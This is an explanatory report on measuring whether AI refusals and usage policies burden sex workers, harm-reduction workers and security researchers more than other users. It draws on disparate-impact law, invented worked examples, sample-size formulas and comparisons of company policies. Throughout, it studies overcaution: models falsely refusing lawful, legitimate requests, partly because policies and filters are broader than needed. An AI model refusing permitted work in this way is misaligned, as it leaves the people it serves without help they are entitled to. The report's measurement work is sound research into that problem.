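# Measuring Whether AI Usage Policies Burden Some Groups More Than Others: Sex Workers, Harm-Reduction Workers and Security Researchers

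## Refusals, usage policies and the idea of disparate impact

An AI company's usage policy sets rules for what people may do with its models. Companies enforce these rules partly by training the models to refuse certain requests. The rules mostly restrict subjects and activities, such as writing malware, obtaining illegal drugs or advertising sexual services, and on paper they apply to every user. But some people lawfully work on these subjects every day, and they can encounter refusals that most users never see. They include sex workers; harm-reduction workers, who reduce the dangers of drug use without requiring people to stop; and security researchers, who study malicious software and weaknesses in computer systems to defend against them.

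In US employment law, a rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but harms one group more than another. Finding out whether usage policies have a disparate impact on sex workers, harm-reduction workers and security researchers is partly a matter of counting refusals, but the count depends on what a refusal is and where it comes from.

### How a written policy becomes a refusal

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers of large general-purpose models. Developers make these restrictions binding by writing them into their terms of service or into the licence that comes with a model. At this stage the policy is a contract with the user and does not affect what the model will answer.

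Developers must take further steps to change a model's answers. The earliest comes before training, when they frequently remove text on restricted subjects from the data. Klyman cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which described reducing "inappropriate erotic content" in this way. A model trained on less text about a subject may give weaker answers about it, and a count of refusals will not include those answers.

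The next step is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples of requests it should decline. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate alternative answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Meta's report on Llama 2 listed human trafficking, self-harm and unqualified medical advice among the risks this training was meant to reduce. The model learns a tendency to refuse, which can depend on the wording of a request as much as on its purpose. Some newer methods put more detailed safety policies into training, but *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that they still leave the model to decide whether a given request falls under the policy.

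Filters work separately from the model's training. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checks the model's output before it reaches the user and can block it. Developers can also run a classifier on the incoming request, which may stop it from reaching the main model. Finally, the company can act against the user by limiting how many queries an account may send or by banning the account.

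Companies largely decide for themselves how strictly to enforce their usage policies. The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their policies to regulators and to firms that build on their models, but Klyman notes that it does not require them to enforce those policies. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI do require providers to act against illegal use, through warnings, reduced functions or suspension. Klyman also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a refusal came from training or a filter. This matters because a company can adjust a filter's threshold fairly easily, whereas a learned tendency to refuse may need retraining.

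Mistakes can enter at any of these stages. Klyman distinguishes the policy that governs users from a "model behaviour policy", which governs the model and is generally broader. A model may therefore refuse a request that the usage policy, correctly applied, would allow, which is called a false refusal or over-refusal. Developers know about this problem. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, released in 2024, described tests of how often the model wrongly treated a harmless prompt as a violation.

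### What counts as a refusal

The simplest case is a full refusal, in which the model declines the whole request. In a partial refusal, it answers only some of the request or withholds the usable detail, as when it names the family a piece of malware belongs to but leaves out the addresses a defender needs to block. A vague answer can have the same effect without declining anything. For example, a model asked about two specific drugs may reply that mixing substances is risky and suggest seeing a doctor. Blocking an account ends all use of the service, including for tasks unrelated to the violation.

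Tang and colleagues count much of this as refusal. Their definition covers any case in which a model fails, explicitly or implicitly, to engage with a request in the way expected in that context, including answers that change the subject. Graders must therefore judge what the context called for, and they may disagree about whether a cautious answer was good advice or an evasion. A narrower definition that counts only open statements of non-compliance is easier to apply but misses vague answers. Refusal rates from two studies are comparable only if the studies define refusal the same way.

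Blocking accounts also makes disparities harder to measure, because banned users stop appearing in the data. A company that counts refusals in its own conversation logs will record none for a user after a ban, so the user's group may look better served than it is.

### Three ordinary requests

A sex worker asks a chatbot to draft a polite message asking a new client for their real name, a workplace telephone number and a reference from another sex worker. The sex worker wants to check for a history of violence before being alone with the client. The request appears to be for help arranging paid sex, which a filter against prostitution or trafficking is meant to detect. The message also asks a stranger for identifying details, as a fraudster might. Selling sex is legal in New Zealand and illegal in most of the United States, so the same message can be part of a legal business or an illegal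 one depending on where the sender lives.

An outreach worker at a needle exchange asks what happens when somebody takes heroin with benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), how soon breathing may fail, and whether naloxone will help. Naloxone reverses the effects of opioids such as heroin but does not act on benzodiazepines, so the answer affects what the worker teaches people to do in an emergency. Somebody planning to take the combination, attempt suicide or poison another person would want much the same facts.

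The third request comes from a security analyst at a hospital who has found an unfamiliar script on an infected laptop. The analyst pastes it in and asks what it does, which files it alters and what server it contacts. A crude filter would rate this request the worst of the three because it contains actual malicious code. Answering it also carries some real risk, since a clear account of how the script avoids detection could help an attacker repair or improve it.

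All of these are dual-use requests, meaning that the answer could serve both a legitimate and a harmful purpose. The outreach worker differs from the poisoner in job and intention, but requests don't reliably include either. Users can state their occupation, but anyone can claim the same one. Some companies respond with verified access, which loosens restrictions for users who prove who they are or what work they do. A hospital's security analyst can provide such proof more easily than someone whose work carries stigma or a risk of arrest.

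A security analyst may ask about malware all day, while an accountant might ask once a year. Even a model that treated identical requests identically would refuse the analyst more often because of task mix, the share of a person's or group's requests that falls in each subject area. An identity effect is a change in the refusal rate when only the user's stated or implied identity changes. Either or both could burden a group, but a high refusal rate due to task mix alone is closer to disparate impact as lawyers first understood it.

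### Disparate impact in US law

The doctrine comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, the Duke Power Company openly restricted Black employees at one North Carolina power station to its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. When the company dropped that policy, it required a high-school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On the day the Civil Rights Act's employment provisions took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work in any other department. These requirements applied to everybody, but according to census figures, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case that the Court cited, 58% of white candidates had passed a similar set of tests, compared with 6% of Black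 candidates.

The Supreme Court did not dispute the lower courts' finding of no intention to discriminate, but it held that the Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation." The Court then asked whether the requirements served a business necessity. The company could not show that they did, because it had adopted them without meaningful study and employees without diplomas were doing the work satisfactorily. If the tests had measured ability to do the job, the company could have kept them despite the unequal figures.

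Later law turned this reasoning into a three-step test, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out. (Title VII is the employment section of the Civil Rights Act.) First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that differences in the make-up of a workforce are not enough on their own. The employer may then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

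In their 1978 guidelines on hiring, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for deciding when a difference between groups is large enough to matter. Agencies will generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The threshold is now used well beyond hiring. Raghavan and Kim (2024) write in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that many efforts by computer scientists to make models fair refer to it as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law. The rule is a guide to when an agency should look more closely, and nothing in its origin makes 80% the right figure for chatbot refusals.

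The federal government has now turned against the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The National Law Review reported that in 2026 the Departments of Transportation, Agriculture and Labor issued final rules removing this liability from their regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also removed it from its credit regulations, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*).

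The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, made the fullest argument on 9 June 2026. It concluded that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, which threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better on it. The Supreme Court then found that the city had discriminated. The Office treats disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent, and holds that a practice need only be rational or helpful to the business to be lawful. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court placed a heavier burden on the employer and considered consequences rather than motive.

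The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private lawsuits or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The 1978 guidelines were still in effect when the Office wrote the opinion. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had submitted its proposed rescission of the guidelines to the White House for review. The commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

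### Occupation, and the case for refusing

None of this law protects the three groups as such. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and it binds employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, not a software company dealing with its users. Occupation is generally not a protected characteristic. The advocacy group Hacking//Hustling argues in *Online Platforms and Sex Worker Discrimination* that companies have wide latitude to exclude sex workers because US law does not protect them as a group. The undated document lists more than 100 companies and products that the group says ban or restrict sex work. The group adds that such bans also fall on trans women and women of colour. That argument resembles the one in *Griggs*, where a diploma was not a protected trait either, but the list draws on terms of service, press reports and personal accounts and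 gives no rates to test it. This report therefore uses "disparate impact" as a measurement term for an uneven burden under a neutral rule, without implying that anyone has been found to have broken the law.

An uneven burden also does not show that a rule is wrong. Refusals exist to prevent harm, and some people who ask how a drug combination stops breathing intend to use it on themselves or someone else. Even people who receive refusals do not see them as simply bad. Tang and colleagues asked 32 people who use chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals to rate the effect of particular refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both close to the midpoint, with wide disagreement inside each group. The sample is small and does not include any of the three occupations as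 such, and the researchers drew their scenarios from news stories and Reddit posts, which lean towards bad experiences.

The last stage of the legal test is probably the most useful one to apply to refusals. Suppose a model wrongly refuses security analysts three times as often as other users. That figure could equally come from a careless filter or from a careful one that stops many attacks. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how much harm the refusals prevent, which refusal rates don't measure, and whether a different rule could prevent as much harm while refusing fewer analysts.

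## How an uneven refusal burden is calculated

A comparison between groups starts with the false refusal rate, which is the share of a group's legitimate requests that the model refuses. If security analysts send 1,000 legitimate requests and the model refuses 90, their rate is 9%. The calculation excludes harmful requests because the policy is meant to refuse them.

Researchers can compare two groups' refusal rates by subtracting one from the other or by dividing. If one group has 9% of its requests refused and other users have 3% refused, the difference is 6 percentage points, or six extra refusals per 100 requests, and the ratio is 3. These measures can give very different impressions when refusals are rare. Rates of 0.9% and 0.1% have a ratio of 9 but differ by less than one refusal per 100 requests.

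Neither measure takes account of how much people use the model or what they lose when it refuses. The refusal burden includes both:

burden per user = number of legitimate requests × false refusal rate × cost of each false refusal

In a hypothetical example, an analyst and an accountant both have a false refusal rate of 5%. The analyst sends 200 legitimate requests a month and loses ten minutes to each refusal, while the accountant sends ten and loses two minutes to each. The analyst therefore loses 100 minutes a month, and the accountant loses one. If refusals are more burdensome in some subjects than in others, researchers have to calculate the burden for each subject and then add the results.

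### Measuring each term

A company can count requests in its own logs if it can tell which users belong to which occupation. Outsiders have to question users or have them keep diaries. Logs and diaries miss requests that people no longer send because they expect a refusal. US hiring law has a similar problem with people who never apply for a job. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a difference too small to fail the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group. Researchers could survey users about tasks they have stopped bringing to a model, though the answers would depend on memory.

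Researchers can calculate the false refusal rate from real conversations or from test prompts they write themselves. Test prompts make it easy to send the same request many times, but researchers choose the mix of subjects, which may not match the mix in any worker's real requests.

Partial refusals complicate the count because studies define them differently. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted responses into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and divided the number of each by the total. They counted a response as a partial refusal if it did what the user asked but added a disclaimer or an ethical caution. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, judged only what the model delivered, so they counted a complete answer with a warning as full compliance. Their middle category was for responses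 that delivered a recognisable part of the task. A model that answered every request in full but always added a warning would have a high partial refusal rate in the first study and a rate of zero in the second. The definition based on delivery seems more useful for measuring burden, because a missing detail can make an answer worthless, while a warning takes only a few seconds to read.

The harm a refusal causes is the hardest term to measure. Researchers can time how long users spend rewording a request or finding another tool, and can record whether they finish the task. Other harms are hard to express in minutes. An outreach worker who can't find out how two drugs interact may give somebody the wrong advice, and the wording of a refusal can also hurt the user. Li and colleagues examined 3,200 responses from 16 models to harmful prompts and found that most models justified their refusals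 on ethical grounds, which the researchers warn may leave users feeling shamed. Because the prompts were deliberately harmful, the study doesn't measure false refusals, but a person with a legitimate request could well receive the same kind of explanation. It is probably better to report lost time, abandoned tasks and distress separately than to combine them into one figure.

### Deciding which requests are legitimate

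All of these calculations require someone to decide which requests the model should have answered. In some experiments the decision is obvious. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked models to rate how polite or offensive a text was, or to say whether one sentence followed from another, and counted every refusal as a false refusal. The decision is less obvious for requests about malware, drugs or paid sex, so these need a written labelling rule.

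The labeling rule tests the model more fairly if it uses only what the model could see: the request, the earlier conversation and any occupation the user stated. The sender's real purpose may not be apparent from these. The rule also has to say whether refusals are judged against the company's policy or against what the occupation lawfully does. If a policy bans a subject outright, every refusal on that subject is correct under the policy, so the false refusal rate can be zero even though people in a lawful occupation get no help. Auditors can deal with this by counting false refusals twice, once against each standard. The gap between the two counts is the burden that comes from the policy itself rather than from mistakes in enforcing it.

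Bad labels can hide a disparity. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a related problem called label bias. Police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people who commit the same minor offences, so a model that learns from arrest records will overstate the risk that Black people pose. Refusal labels could go wrong in the same way if the labellers are alarmed by the same subjects that the model tends to refuse. If security workers send 100 legitimate requests, the model refuses 12.6 of them on average, and labellers wrongly mark six of the refused requests as harmful, those six drop out of both the refusals and the total, and the measured rate falls from 12.6% to 7.0%.

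The main reason to include judges from the occupation is that an outsider may not know that security analysts routinely paste live malware into their tools, or that a sex worker who asks a new client for a reference is following a common safety practice. But these judges may be too generous to their own profession, so it makes sense to pair them with people who know the policy well. Neither group should see the model's response before labelling a request, since a refusal might persuade them that something was wrong with the request. If the judges can't agree on some requests, the auditor can publish two false refusal rates, one that counts the disputed requests as legitimate and one that leaves them out.

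### An invented example

The following figures are invented. Each user sends 100 legitimate requests. General users send two requests on sensitive subjects each, and security workers send 40. The model refuses 20% of sensitive requests and 1% of ordinary ones. In the last column, security workers also state their occupation, which raises the refusal rate for their sensitive requests to 30%.

| | General users | Security workers, job not stated | Security workers, job stated |
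|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive requests | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Refusal rate on sensitive requests | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Sensitive requests refused | 0.4 | 8 | 12 |
| Ordinary requests | 98 | 60 | 60 |
| Ordinary requests refused (1%) | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total refused | 1.38 | 8.6 | 12.6 |

The middle column shows the effect of task mix alone. The model refuses each kind of request at the same rate as it does for general users, but security workers still receive about six times as many refusals. Real models' refusal rates can vary by subject at least this much. In experiments by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 16 models refused on average 14.68% of requests to rate offensiveness, 5.64% of requests to rate politeness and 1.37% of logic questions.

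The gap between general users and security workers who state their job is 12.6 − 1.38 = 11.22 refusals. Task mix accounts for 8.6 − 1.38 = 7.22 of these, and the identity effect accounts for the other 12.6 − 8.6 = 4.0. In this example, a company that removed all bias against people who say they work in security would close only about 36% of the gap. To close the rest, it would have to change how the model handles sensitive subjects.

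The split depends on the order of the steps. If the identity effect is calculated first, it applies only to a general user's two sensitive requests, so it adds 0.2 refusals and leaves 11.02 for task mix. The order matters because 3.8 of the 11.22 refusals need both causes. Security workers send 38 more sensitive requests than general users, and the model refuses an extra 10% of those when the job is stated. Demographers and labour economists face the same problem when they break down gaps in death rates or wages. Starting with task mix is better here because the practical question is how mentioning their job affects security workers who are doing their actual work.

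Real data rarely divide so neatly into two subjects. Suppose a study's "sensitive" category covers both password advice and working attack code, which the model refuses more often, and security workers ask mostly about the code. They will have a higher refusal rate within the category even if the model ignores identity, and the calculation will wrongly report an identity effect. Finer categories reduce this error. An experiment can remove it by sending the same request with different identities attached. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) kept the task the same and changed only the user's stated background or dialect. Such an experiment can't measure task mix, which requires knowing what people in each occupation ask.

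### The same numbers can pass or fail

The four-fifths rule compares rates of success, which for a chatbot would mean getting an answer. In the example, general users get answers to 98.6% of their legitimate requests, and security workers who state their job get answers to 87.4%. The ratio is 0.89, which passes because it is above 0.8. But security workers are refused about nine times as often, at 12.6% of requests compared with 1.38%.

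Both calculations are correct, but the first is insensitive because almost every request succeeds, so even a large proportional change in refusals barely changes the ratio of success rates. If 98.6% of general users' requests succeed, the model would have to refuse more than 21 of every 100 legitimate requests from security workers before the ratio fell below 0.8. Security workers would then be refused about 15 times as often as general users.

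Raghavan and Kim describe the same weakness in hiring. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the rule, with a ratio of 0.75. An employer that hires 90% and 73% passes, although its gap is 17 percentage points and the first employer's is only half a point. They add that courts have generally not adopted the rule as the test for an initial case of disparate impact.

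The agencies that wrote the rule knew it could miss disparities of this kind. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the hiring guidelines describes a hypothetical employer that rejects anybody with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The ratio of their success rates, 90% and 96%, is about 0.94, so the practice passes the rule. The agencies would still find an adverse impact, because Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. By that reasoning, a ninefold difference in refusals would deserve attention too.

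Reporting only the ratio of two groups' answer rates tends to make a disparity look small, while reporting only the ratio of their refusal rates can make a trivial disparity look alarming. Readers need each group's refusal rate, from which they can calculate any comparison.

### One threshold, different error rates

The example so far contains only legitimate requests, but a real filter also has to catch harmful ones. Filters commonly estimate the probability that a request is harmful and refuse everything above a fixed threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive such a threshold for judges deciding whom to detain before trial. Under their assumptions, a judge should detain a defendant when the probability that the defendant will commit a crime is at least the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing the crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold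 is 50%.

The same reasoning applies to refusals. If preventing one misuse does 20 times as much good as refusing one request does harm, the filter should refuse any request with at least a 5% chance of being harmful. Most requests just above that threshold will be legitimate, so a high number of false refusals may simply result from how much harm a single misuse could do.

One threshold can also produce very different false refusal rates for two groups. In another invented case, a filter sorts requests into a higher-risk class, where 20% are harmful, and a lower-risk class, where 1% are. These percentages are the same for both groups. With a threshold of 5%, the filter refuses every request in the higher-risk class and none in the lower-risk class.

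| | General users | Security workers |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk requests | 100 | 500 |
| Lower-risk requests | 900 | 500 |
| Harmful requests, both classes | 29 | 105 |
| Legitimate requests, both classes | 971 | 895 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 80 | 400 |
| False refusal rate | 8.2% | 44.7% |

The filter treats equally risky requests the same way regardless of who sends them, yet security workers' false refusal rate is more than five times that of general users. The company could equalise the rates by answering about 408 of the security workers' 500 higher-risk requests, but about 82 of those 408 would be harmful. It could instead refuse about 358 lower-risk requests from general users, but that would help nobody. Either change would mean treating equally risky requests differently depending on who sent them.

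This conflict is general. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) uses the term "single-threshold fairness" for decisions that apply one risk threshold to everybody. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, since they conflict with calibration whenever groups have different base rates. Here, a group's base rate is the share of its requests that are harmful, and a score is calibrated if a 20% risk means the same thing for every group. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) repeats an example about predicting reoffending in which a single simple rule wrongly labels many more people as high-risk in one group than in another. Among people who would not reoffend, it mislabels 53% in the group with a base rate of 83% and 1% in the group with a base rate of 17%.

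The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that it had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, which many people took as proof of bias. The tool's developers replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both races, meaning that similar shares of the Black and white defendants it rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

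Corbett-Davies and Goel favour the single threshold in many cases, but their argument also contains several reasons for caution in applying it to refusals. One is that a calibrated score can still be unfair. In their example, a bank judges loan applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores may be correct on average for each neighbourhood, but it will turn away reliable borrowers who live in poor areas. A filter that gives every message containing malicious code the same score makes a similar mistake with security workers. If it also considered the rest of the conversation, it might separate most defenders from most attackers and so avoid many of the 400 false refusals in the table without changing the threshold.

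Information about a person's group can also make a risk score fairer. Women with a given COMPAS score reoffended less often than men with the same score, so a judge who ignored sex would detain some women who posed less risk than men who went free. Occupation might work the same way. If verified analysts rarely misuse what they learn, a filter that ignores their status overstates their risk. An unverified claim to be an analyst is much weaker evidence of low risk, because the filter can't distinguish honest analysts from people pretending to be analysts.

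The threshold formula also assumes that a wrong refusal harms everyone equally. If wrongly refusing an outreach worker does ten times as much harm as wrongly refusing a curious student, the formula sets the worker's threshold ten times as high. An uneven false refusal rate is therefore a reason to examine both the filter's scores and the harms assumed in setting its threshold.

### How many requests a comparison needs

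Small samples can produce large disparities by chance. The EEOC's guidance describes an employer who hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule, but under the guidance four hires would not be sufficient evidence. With very large samples, Raghavan and Kim note, a test will detect even slight differences that may not deserve legal action.

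Researchers can calculate in advance how many requests they need. Two conventional choices enter the calculation: a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (the study's "power") of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For two groups with refusal rates p₁ and p₂, and an average rate of p, the standard formula is:

requests per group = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

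A study needs about 435 legitimate requests from each group to distinguish a 5% refusal rate from a 10% one. Larger gaps require fewer requests, so about 80 per group would be enough to detect the difference between 1.38% and 12.6% in the invented example. Detecting the example's identity effect, a rise from 20% to 30% in the refusal rate on sensitive requests, would take about 294 requests with the job stated and 294 without.

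These figures assume that every request is independent, which is unlikely if several come from the same person. An analyst who works on ransomware will send many similar requests, and the model may refuse most of them or none. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of requests from each user and ρ is the correlation between requests from the same user. With ten requests per user and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each group needs about 1,220 requests instead of 435, or 122 people.

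Collecting more requests from each person only slightly reduces the number of people needed. With 100 requests per user, the study would still need 91 people in each group, or about 9,050 requests. This matters most for sex workers and others who may be reluctant to identify themselves to researchers, because long records from a few volunteers can't replace a larger sample.

When researchers put each test prompt to a model several times or to several models, the responses to the same prompt aren't independent. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) allowed for this when they compared responses to prompts about North Koreans and Americans with mental health conditions. They estimated their margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, keeping all the responses to each prompt together. In one of their two datasets, Llama 3.1 refused the North Korean prompts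 1.76 times as often as the American ones, with a 95% interval from 1.51 to 2.07.

### Errors in detecting refusals

Studies with thousands of responses usually use software to identify refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common methods: searching for set phrases such as "I cannot", using a classifier trained to recognise refusals, and asking a general-purpose language model to judge. Phrase searches take the least computing power. According to *CompOrca* (2026), most work uses the same 13 opening phrases, which researchers compiled to score attempts to break through a model's safeguards and later studies found unreliable even for that.

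Phrase lists mostly fail by missing refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, checked a list of 31 phrases against human judgements of 200 responses from 32 models. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mainly those in indirect language, and wrongly flagged about four of the 106 other responses. A trained judge missed seven refusals but wrongly flagged about 13 other responses.

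Phrase lists do better on some material. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a different set of responses, where human annotators agreed on the correct classification, and found that phrase matching was right 90.0% of the time and a trained classifier 96.3%. The annotators disagreed about some responses that only partly complied.

Language models used as judges can also err heavily in the other direction, by labelling substantive answers as refusals. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that the study had first labelled as refusals using phrase matching and a small language model. By majority vote, they found that 136 of them (27.2%) contained a substantive answer. This kind of review is useful, but it can't find refusals that the detector missed, because reviewers see only responses already labelled as refusals.

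Such errors don't cancel out in a comparison, even if the detector treats both groups alike. Suppose the phrase list from *A Blind Spot in Alignment* had the same error rates on the invented example. It would find 56.4% of the real refusals and wrongly flag 3.8% of the answers. The measured rate would be 10.4% for security workers who state their job and 4.5% for general users, so the ratio between them would shrink from its true value of 9 to 2.3. The trained judge, which was more accurate overall, would do worse, giving rates of 22.4% and 13.4%, a ratio of 1.7. General users receive so few refusals that the detector's false alarms outnumber the real ones. The actual distortion would probably be milder, since ordinary requests are likely to produce fewer confusing answers than questions about biosecurity, but a detector's overall accuracy is still a poor guide to how well it measures a gap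 between groups.

If the error rates are known and equal for both groups, researchers can correct for them:

true refusal rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of refusals found − false alarm rate)

With the phrase list's figures, the correction turns 10.4% back into 12.6%. It fails when the detector makes more mistakes for one group, as Kashif and colleagues found. Their phrase list contained "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but 20 of Llama's refusals, all in response to prompts about North Koreans, used a curly one. Without a fix for the apostrophes, the list would have found 38 refusals for North Koreans and 33 for Americans, a ratio of 1.15. With the fix, it found 58 and 33, a ratio of 1.76.

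The overall figures would not have revealed that error. To find such mistakes, researchers have to read a separate random sample of each group's responses, including responses that the detector did not flag. The sample should also cover the subjects on which people in the three occupations are most likely to receive vague or partial answers, because phrase lists classify such answers poorly and even human readers disagree about them.

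Kashif and colleagues note that bias audits often discard refusals before scoring, on the reasonable ground that they have no content to score. When they included the refusals, none of seven common bias measures detected the disparity in refusals. Several rated a polite refusal as free of bias, so including the refusals made the group that the model refused more often look better treated. They recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the usual scores, with a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer.

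## What the written policies restrict and who can obtain an exception

An auditor who measures false refusals against a company's policy first has to work out what the policy allows. The text is good evidence of what the company forbids in principle and which users it makes exceptions for, but it is often vague on the subjects that sex workers, harm-reduction workers and security researchers ask about.

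### Two comparisons of company policies

Klyman recorded every prohibited use listed in the 30 developers' policies as of April 2024. Anthropic's policy listed 69, OpenAI's and Cohere's listed 46 each, and the start-up Reka's listed only 15. Of the 30 policies, 26 listed disinformation and 26 listed harassment, but only eight listed medical advice and seven listed weapons.

These counts measure how specific a policy is, not how strict it is. A developer that bans illegal activity in general also forbids selling heroin, but it gets a lower count than one that lists controlled substances separately. A longer policy may even help people who work on restricted subjects, because it has more room to state exceptions.

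In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They listed each clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, then checked the other four companies' terms against the list and added anything it lacked. They also noted which of 15 broad categories each company covered. Anthropic covered all 15, partly because the categories came from its terms and OpenAI's.

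All five companies banned illegal activity but gave very different examples of it. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google had specific terms against sexually explicit content, while OpenAI and xAI did not. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek banned breaking into computer systems. The comparison table leaves this category blank for Google and xAI, but that doesn't mean they permit attacks. According to the accompanying text, all five companies had some language about disrupting services.

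Davidson and colleagues identified two problems for security researchers. OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security and intelligence uses, but Davidson's team found no direct way to apply, so a project with military funding might be unable to use OpenAI's models at all. The terms also prohibited deliberately breaking through a model's safeguards, which is how independent researchers find weaknesses in them. Other restrictions affected psychologists whose experiments involve deception and social scientists who infer people's emotions or personality from text. Davidson's team recommends a standard "research use" addendum that would permit such work under ethical oversight. They worked only from the documents and did not interview anyone whose research the terms had affected.

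Comparisons like these go out of date quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic had no specific term on non-consensual intimate images of adults, according to Davidson and colleagues, but its current policy bans them.

### The rules in late 2026

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. The table below compares it with Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* and with Google's rules as Davidson and colleagues described them a year earlier.

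| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving adults | No general ban; bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | Bans explicit content, including erotic chat | Bans explicit content |
| Sexual services | Not named; bans illicit services | Bans facilitating prostitution | Bans illegal activity |
| Drugs | Not named; bans illicit goods | Bans illegal production, acquisition, sale and distribution | Bans illegal activity |
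| Computer security | Bans breaching another's system | Bans a list of attacks; exempts authorised research | No separate category for breaching systems |

### Sex workers

Anthropic bans depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, and erotic chat. It makes no exception for adults who produce such material lawfully, so a performer can't use Claude to write explicit captions for a subscription site.

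The rule on sexual services is harder to interpret. Anthropic forbids users to engage in or facilitate "human trafficking or prostitution", under a heading about illegal activity. The heading suggests that the ban applies only where prostitution is illegal, but the preceding item, on drugs, begins with the word "illegally", and the item on prostitution has no such qualifier. A sex worker in New Zealand, where the work is legal, can't tell from the text whether the ban applies there. Nor is it clear whether a message that screens a client for safety "facilitates" prostitution. Anthropic adds that its rules don't categorically exclude any line of business, so a sex worker can presumably get help with a tax return.

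OpenAI's usage policies don't mention prostitution. They ban "illicit activities, goods, or services" without defining "illicit", which can mean either unlawful or disapproved of. If it means unlawful, the rule's effect on sex workers depends on the law where they live. OpenAI's separate *Commerce policies* (2026) prohibit selling pornography through its shopping features.

Some rules unrelated to sex could also affect how sex workers protect themselves. Anthropic prohibits using its models to rate people's trustworthiness without their knowledge or consent, and OpenAI prohibits evaluating individuals based on their social behaviour or personal traits. The companies probably had social scoring by governments or businesses in mind, but a sex worker who pastes in a new client's messages and asks whether the client seems dangerous is asking for something similar. OpenAI also bans compiling or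 distributing private information about people without their authorisation, which could apply to the lists of violent clients that sex workers share with each other.

OpenAI has changed its position on erotica several times. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that the company once prohibited all sexual content. In early 2025 it revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, so that only sexual content involving minors was always prohibited. The blogger Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that erotica was now classed as "sensitive" content, which the models could produce in appropriate contexts. Eight months after the revision, OpenAI said it would loosen the rules further for adults.

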